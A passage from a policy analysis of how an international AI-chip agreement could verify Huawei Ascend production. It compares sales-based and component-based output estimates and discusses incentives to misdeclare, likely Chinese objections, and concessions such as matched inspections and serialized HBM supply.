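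The second estimate starts from the roughly $12 billion of AI chip revenue that Huawei expects in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the 950DT, so the 320,000 chips in the last two rows would bring in $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that Cambricon's main chip sold for about $8,500 on average in 2025. If Huawei charged the same for its other models, the remaining $5.6 billion would come from about 660,000 of them.

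The sales estimate therefore comes to about 980,000 chips, a third below the component estimate. For Huawei to sell 1.5 million, the 950PR and 910C would have to cost under $5,000 each, much less than Cambricon charges for a weaker chip. Huawei may also keep some chips for its own cloud business, which would not appear as sales, and chips finished late in the year would bring in revenue only in 2027. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei aimed for up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. That older plan would yield up to 800,000 two-die chips, which is closer to the sales estimate.

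The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI takes its figure of 750,000 for the 950PR from a press report of Huawei's plans, and the $12 billion in sales is also Huawei's expectation. Epoch AI's total is 880,000 H100-equivalents, while the sales estimate implies about 560,000. The difference of about 320,000 is just over 1% of what Nvidia will ship in 2026, but it would fill 32 data centres of the smallest size that satellites reliably detect.

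SMIC and its packagers take about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates that Tom's Hardware reports. If Huawei makes 1.5 million chips a year, about a million are in production at any time, and a first declaration that covered only finished chips would miss them. But the long cycle helps inspectors, because a monthly visitor would have about eight chances to find each undeclared wafer.

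### Reasons to understate and overstate

China would want to understate its output if the agreement capped production, or if China planned to build a hidden cluster. Fear of sanctions is another reason to understate, since a low figure attracts less attention from officials in Washington who want tighter controls.

China could also have reasons to overstate its capacity. If negotiators set each country's cap as a share of its past production, a high opening figure would let China make more chips every year afterwards. Strong production figures also support Beijing's argument that export controls have failed. Ma quotes a Chinese industry analyst who says the gap with the international frontier is "no longer wide". Companies may mislead their own government too, because a fab that reports good yields can expect more subsidies, and Beijing could then unknowingly sign a false declaration.

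Inspectors need different evidence for each kind of lie. Scanner counters, scrap and hidden chips can expose understated output. Overstated output is easier to catch, because the chips have to appear in somebody's inventory. If China declared 1.5 million Ascends and its data centres and warehouses held a million, it would have to explain the other half million. Overstated capacity is harder to disprove, since idle tools leave no chips to count. The agreement should therefore base any cap on chips that inspectors have counted, not on claimed capacity.

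### What Beijing might object to, and what it might accept

Researchers wrote the existing treaty drafts, so Beijing's objections can only be inferred. The most obvious is that a list of plants, tools and suppliers would also serve as a list of sanctions targets. This fear has a basis, since SemiAnalysis urges the US government to sanction CXMT in the same report that estimates the company's capacity, and complains that the previous administration failed to do so. If outside estimates are already used to argue for sanctions, exact figures would be more useful for that purpose.

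China could also object that the burden is unequal. The United States and its allies control the most important tools, so they could cut off a Chinese plant after learning what it lacked, while China has no comparable hold over TSMC. The tool register would rely on Dutch and Japanese companies' records, so China's rivals would have more ways to check its declarations than it would have to check theirs. But most inspections would take place outside China. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips in 2026 will have about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei's, and TSMC, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron would have to account for nearly all of it.

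A promise not to use declarations as a basis for sanctions would be a natural first concession. This promise would be hard to enforce, because Washington could say it had learned about a plant from its own intelligence. A clearer rule would bar new sanctions on any declared plant while the verification body found it in compliance, whatever the source of the information. Congress might reject this rule, and Beijing would remember that the United States left the Iran deal while inspectors were still reporting compliance.

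Matching access would address the complaint about burden. For every Chinese plant that opened to inspectors, one of the same kind would open in the United States, South Korea or Taiwan. Packaging plants are the best place to start because they are the easiest to inspect. Epoch AI considers packaging a relative strength of China's, so neither side would have much more to lose than the other. Logic fabs are harder to match, because a Chinese inspector could learn far more from TSMC's 2 nm line than an American could from SMIC's lines. Inspectors at logic fabs might see only wafer boxes, scanner counters and scrap. In Taiwan, the inspectors would come from third countries, as suggested earlier.

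Beijing would probably be most interested in relief from controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In trade talks, Chinese officials asked Washington to loosen restrictions on HBM but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC, according to SemiAnalysis. Agreeing would be a large concession for Washington. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei could make more than 5 million Ascend 910C AI chips in 2026 if it had memory for every die, compared with about 300,000 using Chinese HBM alone.

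A safer offer would be a fixed number of finished HBM stacks each year, with serial numbers, delivered only to declared packaging plants. Each stack would have to be accounted for in a declared chip or as scrap, and the supplier could stop deliveries if any were missing. Spare parts for declared tools could be supplied on the same terms. The offer will lose value as CXMT expands. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei would have if it relied only on Chinese supplies, and 11 times as much in 2028.
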